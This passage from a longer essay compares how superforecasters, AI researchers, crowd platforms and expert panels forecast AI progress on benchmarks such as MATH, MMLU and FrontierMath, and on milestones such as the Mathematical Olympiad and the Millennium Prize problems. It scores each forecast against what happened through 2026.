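That MMLU case was close, and the verdict depends on the date of the score used. The crowd's median was 90.2%, and even odds of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile imply that this percentile was about the same. CodeSOTA's *MMLU*, a table of reported scores, lists 88.7% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models from the spring and early summer of 2024, and 92.3% for o1-preview, which OpenAI released that September. The superforecasters' 7.2% therefore fits a result from the middle of the year. The autumn score would have been above their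 95th percentile.

Gaps of a point or two are also hard to interpret. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, warn that MMLU scores are hard to compare because developers often produce them in inconsistent ways. Mai and Liang therefore tested many models with identical, simple prompts.

The AI experts' forecast distribution for MATH, which had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, gives a rough estimate of the actual result. If 21.4% of their probability lay above the result, it was in the high 80s, close to the 88.9% that Metaculus forecast in August 2023. That later crowd forecast was therefore a reasonable substitute for the actual MATH result.

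A more even comparison uses Metaculus's forecasts from July 2022, while the XPT was running. Its medians for June 2024 were then 83% on MATH and 88% on MMLU. The MATH median was only three points above the AI experts' 80%, and both forecasts were several points too low. The MMLU median was nearly right. Metaculus was still closer, but its lead over the AI experts on MATH was much smaller than Steinhardt's method suggested.

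The order of the bottom two, the superforecasters and Hypermind, is the least certain part of the ranking. In the first stage of the XPT, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. In the same month, Hypermind's median for 2023 was already 64.1%. The superforecasters look better than Hypermind because Steinhardt used their final forecasts, from about October, and because Hypermind did so badly on MMLU.

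Some disagreement about MATH also concerns whether the rules allowed models to use calculators or code, and forecasters who read the rules differently were predicting different things. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3%, above the AI experts' median for the following year. One commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that calculators and scripts had never been allowed, since students can't use them in these competitions and many problems become easy with them. Another found nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded them.

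### The Mathematical Olympiad

The largest surprise of the four XPT questions came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual competition in which the world's best school students write proofs. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025, and OpenAI announced its result on the 19th. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast of gold by 2025, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The gap between the groups is clearer on the log score, at −3.77 for the superforecasters and −2.45 for the experts.

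Metaculus had a similar question open in 2022, and its crowd also predicted too late a date. In the comments on Steinhardt's July 2022 post, one reader was surprised that the crowd's date for Olympiad gold had barely moved after Minerva. Another replied that the date had moved from ten years away to seven. That would put it at about 2029, four years after the event.

This doesn't show whether the crowd beat the XPT groups, because a median of 2029 is compatible with giving 2025 a chance of 3% or of 15%. The questions also differed, at least in their later form. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires an open-source system, which OpenAI's was not, and this condition should push its dates later. In March 2025 its 284 forecasters had a median of 2026 and a lower quartile of 2025, so even with the condition they gave roughly a one-in-four chance of success that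 year. The XPT's participants had stopped forecasting more than two years earlier.

Metaculus' rules also require the AI to be tested on the most recent Olympiad, so that it cannot have seen the problems in training. The wager described in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had similar terms but no open-source condition, which makes it closer to the XPT question. The bettor won because of the news from OpenAI, but that news did not resolve the Metaculus question.

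An IMO gold medal is an erratic measure of AI's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that the score needed for gold depends only on how the human contestants do, and that people and AI systems find different problems hard. A set of problems that suited AI badly could have delayed the medal by a year even if AI's ability were the same. This is a reason not to read much into the exact year, but it hardly justifies a forecast of 2.3%.

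### Why the forecasts were too low

The superforecasters' first MATH forecast seems to have been too low mainly because they missed the news about Minerva, which had scored 50.3% at about the time they answered. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, which left almost no room for improvement over two years. Steinhardt suggests that some of them ran out of time, and that the AI experts may have looked better simply because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts during the tournament. At least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's first contest as a warning against underestimating progress, so the later XPT forecasts already partly reflected that lesson.

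The forecasters of 2021 could not have known about Minerva, but they could have allowed for a similar advance. MATH's creators had reported that scores were rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Minerva combined several improvements. Google trained it further on mathematical and technical writing, had it write out its reasoning step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. That last method alone added almost 17 points to its MATH score.

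Sudden jumps like this are common on new benchmarks, because few people have yet tried to do well on them. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review gave the example of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The best score on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. A forecaster who had looked up several such cases would have had reason to give 50% a real chance, instead of extending a slow trend from two or three models.

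Anchoring on the current score probably held Hypermind's forecasts down. A person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT recalled that Hypermind's page plotted the current score, and guessed that this drew less informed forecasters towards it. Its MMLU forecast for 2023 fits that explanation. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the science and maths subjects, scoring 75.0% there to Chinchilla's 54.9%. Those subjects are 19 of the 57. Steinhardt calculated what a model with both sets of strengths would score:

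67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was 72.5%, less than AI could already score if a developer combined two existing models. Steinhardt started his forecast from 74.2%. MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. He assumed progress would slow to three-quarters of that rate, which added 10.8 points over the year and gave 85%. A separate estimate based on likely improvements gave 79%. He settled on 82%, partly because he saw an 18% chance that nobody would publish a record-setting language model.

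For MATH, he also started from the trend and then adjusted it. The score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the test appeared, and continuing at that pace would have given 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gives 71%.

He later checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. Most of the improvements he had listed did happen. But he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data, and that a new model might be worse than Minerva in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less specialised maths training. These two omissions partly cancelled out on MATH.

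The medians were wrong, and narrow intervals made the forecasts worse. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, so some forecasters could not express their full uncertainty. Eli Lifland, an entrant who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's timelines, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the 2022 result without the limit. For MATH, he had not used the full width available, and he thought the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

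Another forecast from that period suggests that neither the software nor the small prizes explain most of the error. The contest offered $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each question. Steinhardt paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and the team used software without the limit. They gave about a 25% chance that the 2026 result would be above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

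The XPT's AI experts had the same problem, but to a lesser degree. Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to their 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. By August 2023, the Metaculus forecast gave a 7% chance of a result above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice, because most people new to forecasting underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

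Steinhardt was surprised that experts had overtaken generalist forecasters between his two reviews. He suspected that experts are careless in conversation but more careful when someone records their numbers and offers a reward, and that those who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. Some people close to AI companies also had information that nobody else did. The participant who described Hypermind's page skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public.

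## How well did researcher surveys date tasks that AI can now do?

In the 2016 round of ESPAI, AI researchers' dates for specific tasks were too early about as often as they were too late. In the 2022 round, AI managed every task that judges could settle by 2023 before the median date, and it could already do three of them when the researchers answered. The dates given in 2023 for coding tasks have also proved too late. These verdicts are less certain than those on benchmarks because the survey had no resolution rules, so the people who scored it had to supply their own.

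### Scoring answers that came without rules

ESPAI asks when each task will be "feasible", meaning that a leading, well-funded lab could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe this directly. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab tried. In 2016, for example, researchers gave a 90% chance that AI could beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2022. No system had done so by early 2023, but leading labs had little reason to spend a year on it.

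Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, handled this by allowing a year between a task becoming feasible and a lab publicly doing it (Levermore 2023). He scored the 2016 answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, so he looked at which tasks researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that labs had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks by then, with a 90% range of 7 to 15, and thought his method probably undercounted.

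The task descriptions also leave room for disagreement. One task is to write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, which sorts a list, when the system is "given only" a specification and some examples. A language model has usually seen quicksort many times in training, so whether it passes depends on whether "given" covers the training data or just the user's request. Two other tasks require AI to answer factual questions better than an expert, "having found the answers on the internet". *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, dates both achievements to 2022, although ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI released it in November of that year. Alexander also counts transcribing speech and creating video of a scene from a new angle as done when he scores the 2016 survey answers, but not when he scores the 2022 ones.

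The forecasts can be ambiguous because answers depend on how the question is asked. In 2016, researchers who gave the year by which AI had an even chance of composing a top-40 song had a median of ten years away, but Levermore notes that others put the chance of this happening within ten years at a median of only 27.5%. The survey team also fits a curve to each person's answers, which can add errors. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The raw answers are therefore safer for checking whether an event fell outside the range people expected.

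### Forecast dates and results

The 2016 and 2022 columns below give Alexander's numbers for the median year in which researchers saw a 50% chance that AI could do each task. The 2023 column gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%, where a published figure or description provides it.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached | Basis for the date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
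| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | – | 2019 | Alexander |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | – | 2021 | Alexander |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2025 | 2021, or 2023–24 | Alexander; 80,000 Hours |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | – | 2022 | Alexander |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | – | 2022 | Alexander |
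| Answer questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2032 | – | 2022 | Alexander |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | – | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | – | 2023 | Alexander |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam maths competition | 2051 | 2027 | – | By 2026 | Olympiad gold-medal level in 2025 |
| Build a website that takes payments | Not asked | Not asked | By 2028 | By 2026 | Abilities of coding agents |
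| Fine-tune a language model | Not asked | Not asked | By 2028 | By 2026 | Abilities of coding agents |

"By 2026" is the latest possible date for tasks that neither Levermore nor Alexander dated. AI agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a lab could probably have got AI to do the payment site and fine-tuning tasks earlier. The 2023 respondents' dates for both tasks were therefore at least two years too late.

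Researchers predicted that AI would be able to write simple Python code between one and six years later than it could, depending on whose figures one uses. 80,000 Hours puts the 2022 survey's forecast at about 2027, probably because it uses the combined curve rather than the median answer. It thinks AI may have met the survey's description of the task in 2023 and definitely had by 2024.

### The 2016 answers

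Researchers had given eight of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by Levermore's cut-off, and AI had done four of them. It had also done six of the other 24. Levermore estimates that researchers expected about nine successes in total, and he found ten. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

He then tested whether different dates would have scored better. Multiplying every wait by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31. He concluded that researchers had been fairly accurate about the general pace of progress and which areas would move fastest.

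The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Nine expected successes out of 32 is an average chance of 28%. Someone who gave that same 28% to every task would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 = 0.22

which is almost as good as the researchers' 0.21. Their opinions about which tasks were easier barely improved the result. Levermore's method is slightly harsh, because it rounds most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, and he thinks his simplifications add 5–10% to the score. But one changed verdict matters more than that. He decided, weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, that AI could not yet write the history essay. Counting the essay as done would raise the score to 0.24.

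The tasks that took longer than researchers expected were mostly games and physical work. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance by about 2021 of beating the best *StarCraft* players, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry as well as a shop worker. AI had done none of these by early 2023. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close on *StarCraft*, having already beaten 99.8% of human players, but the task was to beat the best players while working from video of the screen.

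The 2016 medians erred in both directions. Alexander counts six tasks that arrived before them and six that arrived after them or were overdue, though by the dates in his table, at least seven were late.

### The 2022 answers

Alexander found no such balance in the 2022 round, where AI had done nine tasks before their median forecast dates and was late on none. That count exaggerates the contrast with 2016, because no task could have been late when he scored the answers in 2023. The earliest median date was 2024, for *Angry Birds*.

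A fairer test is how likely the researchers thought such early dates were. For eight of the nine tasks, they gave a date that early less than a 10% chance. If their answers to all 32 questions were well calibrated, this should have happened for about three tasks at most. Some of the nine tasks were judged generously, including those that involve answering factual questions, but a stricter judge would have to reject most of the nine to bring the total down to three.

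AI had already done three of the tasks before the 2022 survey began. The AI Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to do this in 2027. Grace and colleagues had kept all the tasks from the 2016 survey, including those AI had already done, so that they could compare the rounds. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a solved problem, and so imagined a harder version of it.

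Alexander checked this explanation against five tasks that he credits ChatGPT with solving. ChatGPT came out four months after the survey closed, so the tasks were still unsolved when researchers answered and these were not trick questions. The median forecasts were still four to ten years away. Researchers also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and those that AI achieved.

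He suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks of a moderately hard problem as five to ten years away will give that answer in both 2016 and 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median task moved three years later, about halfway between no change and the six-year shift expected if people gave the same number of years each time. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because AI happened to master many moderately hard tasks within five to ten years.

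### The same tasks on other platforms and panels

Competition mathematics allows a rough comparison between researchers and a crowd. In the summer of 2022, ESPAI's median date for AI matching the best Putnam entrants was 2027, while Metaculus forecasters expected an Olympiad gold medal in about 2029. The contests differ, and the Putnam is for university students, but researchers do not seem to have expected slower progress than the crowd did. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025, before either date.

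The survey and panel forecasts can also be compared on a harder task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem without further human input, which ESPAI added in 2023. The survey's date for it was about 2050. This date is inferred from AI Impacts' figure of around 2030 for a bestselling novel and Grace and colleagues' report that respondents expected the novel 20 years before the mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2037. This earlier date does not show that LEAP's panellists were better forecasters, because they had two more years of news and an easier condition that counted substantial help.

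The Putnam is the only task in the table with a matched forecast from a crowd platform or panel. For the other tasks, the table shows how far off the researchers were, but not whether other forecasters would have done better.

### Do the survey's methods explain the errors?

Critics of ESPAI often suggest that people worried about AI are more likely to respond. That would probably make the dates too early, but the 2022 survey's dates were too late. Other imbalances could matter more. In samples that Grace and colleagues compared in 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Some of the industry researchers who did not respond may have known about unreleased models. The team found that neither citations nor years in the field significantly affected HLMI dates, but it did not report the same check for individual tasks.

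AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) offered respondents $50, so the criticism that respondents are unpaid doesn't apply to that year. In a pilot, the team offered the money to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. More of the paid group responded, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The payment was for completing the survey and didn't depend on the accuracy of the forecasts.

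The criticism that respondents rushed is fairer. The median respondent in 2023 took about 16 minutes to answer questions on tasks, human-level AI and social risks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told people to expect about 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses". In 2023, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell for later years, which is impossible, and the team removed those answers. Rushing could encourage the habit Alexander describes of answering in round numbers of years. But it does not explain why the 2022 answers were worse than those from 2016, when the survey was very similar.

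Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016, so comparing the two surveys mostly shows how two groups did, not whether individuals got worse at forecasting. But both groups came from the same two conferences, and the choice of conference seems to matter little. When the 2023 survey added other venues, respondents from those venues gave dates within about half a year of those from the original two conferences for nearly every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that recontacted the 2016 respondents, some of whom answered again. Researchers in the 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had, so the later dates given in 2022 were not part of a steady trend.

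One objection is that publishing AI research is poor preparation for dating milestones. 80,000 Hours points out that a researcher can succeed by specialising in one type of algorithm without following the rest of the field. The answers about poker are consistent with this, since they show that many respondents did not know what AI had already done. Grace and colleagues largely accept the point, and cite earlier research in which subject experts forecast poorly. They add that answers to many questions vary so much that few individuals can be close to the truth, although the average of many poor guesses can still be accurate. For tasks that AI can now do, the average was reasonably accurate in the 2016 survey but not in the 2022 survey.

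In its reply to critics, AI Impacts calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates. It defends collecting them because governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That justifies running the survey, but not relying on its exact years. Levermore proposes putting the same questions to researchers, professional forecasters and political commentators, and asking what will have happened by a given date instead of what will be feasible.

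## Who has been closer on questions about 2025 and 2026?

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself had expected. He concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Results from LEAP and an open survey by AI Digest also show that forecasts were usually too low, but they give less support to his claim that superforecasters did worse than experts.

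### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of its experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He also looked at a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, his own March 2025 article, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. He checked how far each forecast was from the latest figures, but didn't calculate Brier or log scores.

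Three of his measures are technical. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. METR's *80% time horizon* is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. *Annualised* revenue is a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | What others expected | What Todd expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's figure | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
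| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists, end of 2025 | 4% | Not given | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | Not given | About $65 billion |
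| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

The groups made these forecasts at different times, which favours those that answered later. The researchers answered in December 2024, in the ESPAI round whose results AI Impacts published in 2026. LEAP's panellists answered their own question about famous maths problems eight months later, and gave their time-horizon forecasts only in spring 2026.

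Todd also scored several forecasts before their deadlines. A benchmark record can only rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July but can't prove too high until the year is over. His list would therefore contain few overestimates even if forecasters had made many, although the forecasts that events have already overtaken remain wrong. Todd's own revenue forecast, which he says may turn out too high, was still open when he wrote. The same problem affected Alexander's count of early and late milestones in ESPAI's 2022 answers.

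One of the misses is partly due to bad data. The question about AI at work gave LEAP's panellists a baseline of 2% of work hours. Murphy and colleagues explain that this figure came from an early version of a study, and that the later version implies about 4.1% for November 2024. A forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 was double the baseline panellists saw, but slightly below the revised figure for a year earlier.

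Company leaders are the hardest group to compare, because they mostly made remarks instead of giving probabilities. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Some dated predictions fit this. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, and would do so within "a year or year and a half". AI solved one after 20 months, but it was OpenAI's AI, not Google DeepMind's. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, lists Aidan McLau's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one during 2025. But Todd's rule is generous, because it allows predictions up to three times as long as promised, and nobody gives LEAP's panellists the same allowance.

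Some forecasts of slow progress were also correct. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd considers that forecast correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single AI system would complete more than four of an agreed set of tasks by the end of 2025.

Todd's own results were reasonable. On three of his five LEAP questions, the result was inside his interval, although two of those three questions were still open. LEAP asks for 25th and 75th percentiles, so about half of the results should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's range. But both of his misses were much too low. He explains that AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and that he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low benchmark scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale,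 a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can be a sign of larger ones later.

### The volunteers' forecasts for 2025

LEAP has no open crowd, so the closest substitute for these years is AI Digest's survey, which collected forecasts for the end of 2025 around the start of that year. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part, most of whom found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. The survey's definition of HLMI, as Epoch AI gives it, is worded almost the same as ESPAI's and appears to include physical work, but the AI Futures Project describes it as covering only cognitive tasks.

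| Question for the end of 2025 | Best or latest figure when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
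| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which changed two of the "latest figures" after about a third of respondents had already answered. The forecast for RE-Bench, where 1 is the score of human experts, may be less accurate than it looks. The result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a better, untested model might have scored higher.

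Some respondents misjudged Cybench because they relied on a general impression that the test was hard and did not extend the trend in its scores. Others wrongly expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected the score to approach 90%, since benchmark scores often near the maximum quickly once progress starts, but it did not get that high.

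The revenue question gave an out-of-date starting point. Its $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the total for the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of about 3.4 times. Applying the same growth to the correct figure gives

6.4 × (16 / 4.7) = 21.8

or about $22 billion, which is still more than a quarter below the result. Most of the error therefore came from expecting slower growth. Revenue actually rose about 4.8 times in a year. Epoch AI points out that these respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone, yet they still missed this.

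Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is about the same as answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give beginners useful help with such weapons. OpenAI's rating doesn't settle whether they were right, since the laboratory trial described earlier found no significant benefit for beginners.

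The comparison of AGI dates left open whether AI Digest's volunteers expect HLMI by about 2030 because they follow AI closely or because of the people they associate with. The benchmark results help answer this, because the volunteers' forecasts were not generally too high. An exaggerated view of current progress therefore does not seem to explain their dates.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and those with later dates did very slightly better. The results therefore don't show that 2030 is the right date. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks leave out much of what human workers do. Three AI Futures Project staff, who expect powerful AI soon, did well on the leaderboard of 413, where Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo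 41st. But all three made their largest errors by overestimating progress on software or machine-learning benchmarks.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's questions allow a closer comparison because experts, superforecasters and the public answered them at the same time with the same background information. The table shows median forecasts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What has happened |
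|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | Not given | Not given | At least 33% |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

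FrontierMath produced the clearest error. The problems are unpublished and usually take specialists hours or days, and LEAP's question covers the three easier of its four tiers. The experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was too low but not badly so, since their median 75th percentile was 41.3%, just above the result. Their forecasts for later years failed much more seriously. By September 2026 AI had scored 94%, above the experts' median 75th percentile for the end of 2030, which was 93%. In other words, AI had reached a level that the typical expert thought it had at most a one-in-four chance of exceeding more than four years later. (LEAP's rules call for the problem set of April 2025, so a later revision of the problems could change the official figure.)

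The experts had evidently expected progress to slow. The best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about 34% at the end of 2025 and 77% at the end of 2027. The experts' median forecasts were 31% and 55%. Some of those who gave low forecasts wrote that scores were approaching the flat end of an S-shaped curve. Others saw language models as systems for repeating patterns in text, and so doubted that they could ever do advanced mathematics.

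AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's experts both forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents came closer, with 40% against 31%, although they answered about half a year earlier and so had less information about 2025. Part of the difference may be due to the starting figures, since AI Digest gave the 24% that o3 had reached, while LEAP gave 19%, the best result in Epoch AI's own tests. Even so, this comparison favours the open survey of volunteers over the recruited panel.

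The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. Panellists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

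But this benchmark is a coarse measure. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so the experts' 14% amounts to about two problems. Earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by any AI. If the 15 problems are a random sample of similar ones, a score of five is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Todd's figure of 53% for the same period would correspond to eight problems out of 15, perhaps from another model or another quarter's set. The experts' forecast was too low by either count, but the size of the error is uncertain.

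In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizon at the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, but on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months left in the year, that was already above the public's median forecast and close to the medians of the experts and superforecasters. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, all three medians will be too low.

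The public did worse than the other two groups on most questions, but these results don't support Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts. Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and superforecasters gave a slightly higher one for the time horizon. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon two years sooner than experts did and nine years sooner than the public did. Todd's ranking agrees with the XPT's benchmark results and with Murphy and colleagues' finding that superforecasters expected slightly less progress overall in LEAP's first three surveys. The difference between superforecasters and experts is much smaller than it was in 2022, and on some questions it has reversed.

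### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by August 2025, when LEAP began asking whether AI would solve one or substantially help to do so. The LEAP results show a wide range of opinion behind the experts' medians:

| Deadline | Lower quartile of experts | Median expert | Upper quartile of experts |
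|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. Todd gave 7% for 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

Todd says AI first solved one of the problems, the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, on 20 November. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That proof alone meets the question's condition, more than a year before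 the earliest deadline. On that basis, the experts' 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81. An expert at the 90th percentile, who gave 44.5%, would get 0.31, still worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

LEAP's rules are stricter than the question suggests. It resolves as "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only previous award took more than seven years. LEAP requires only a report, so the question could resolve sooner, but many panellists cited the delay as a reason for their low probabilities for 2027 and 2030. The 2027 question could therefore resolve as "No" even if AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

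A forecaster who thought fairly highly of AI could therefore still give a low probability for 2027 if they expected the Clay Institute to be slow. The forecast for 2030 is more informative because it leaves four years for checking, and its median was still only 20%. Much of the doubt in the written explanations was about AI itself. One mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but apparently could not do deeply creative work. Another expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's remark, while many of the others ignored it or dismissed it as corporate promotion.

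The researchers ESPAI surveyed in December 2024 did worse. Their median date for this kind of achievement was about 2054, whereas the forecasts of LEAP's experts implied an even chance by about 2037. The ESPAI question was about what AI could do without further human input, which is a harder condition than substantial help. But it didn't require official verification, so the Clay Institute's slowness can't explain the late date.

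### When would AI match superforecasters?

In one question, LEAP asked superforecasters to predict when AI would beat them at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasts of real events with those that superforecasters made in 2024. It uses *market questions*, drawn from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. According to Epoch AI, the scores run from 0% to 100% and are adjusted for question difficulty.

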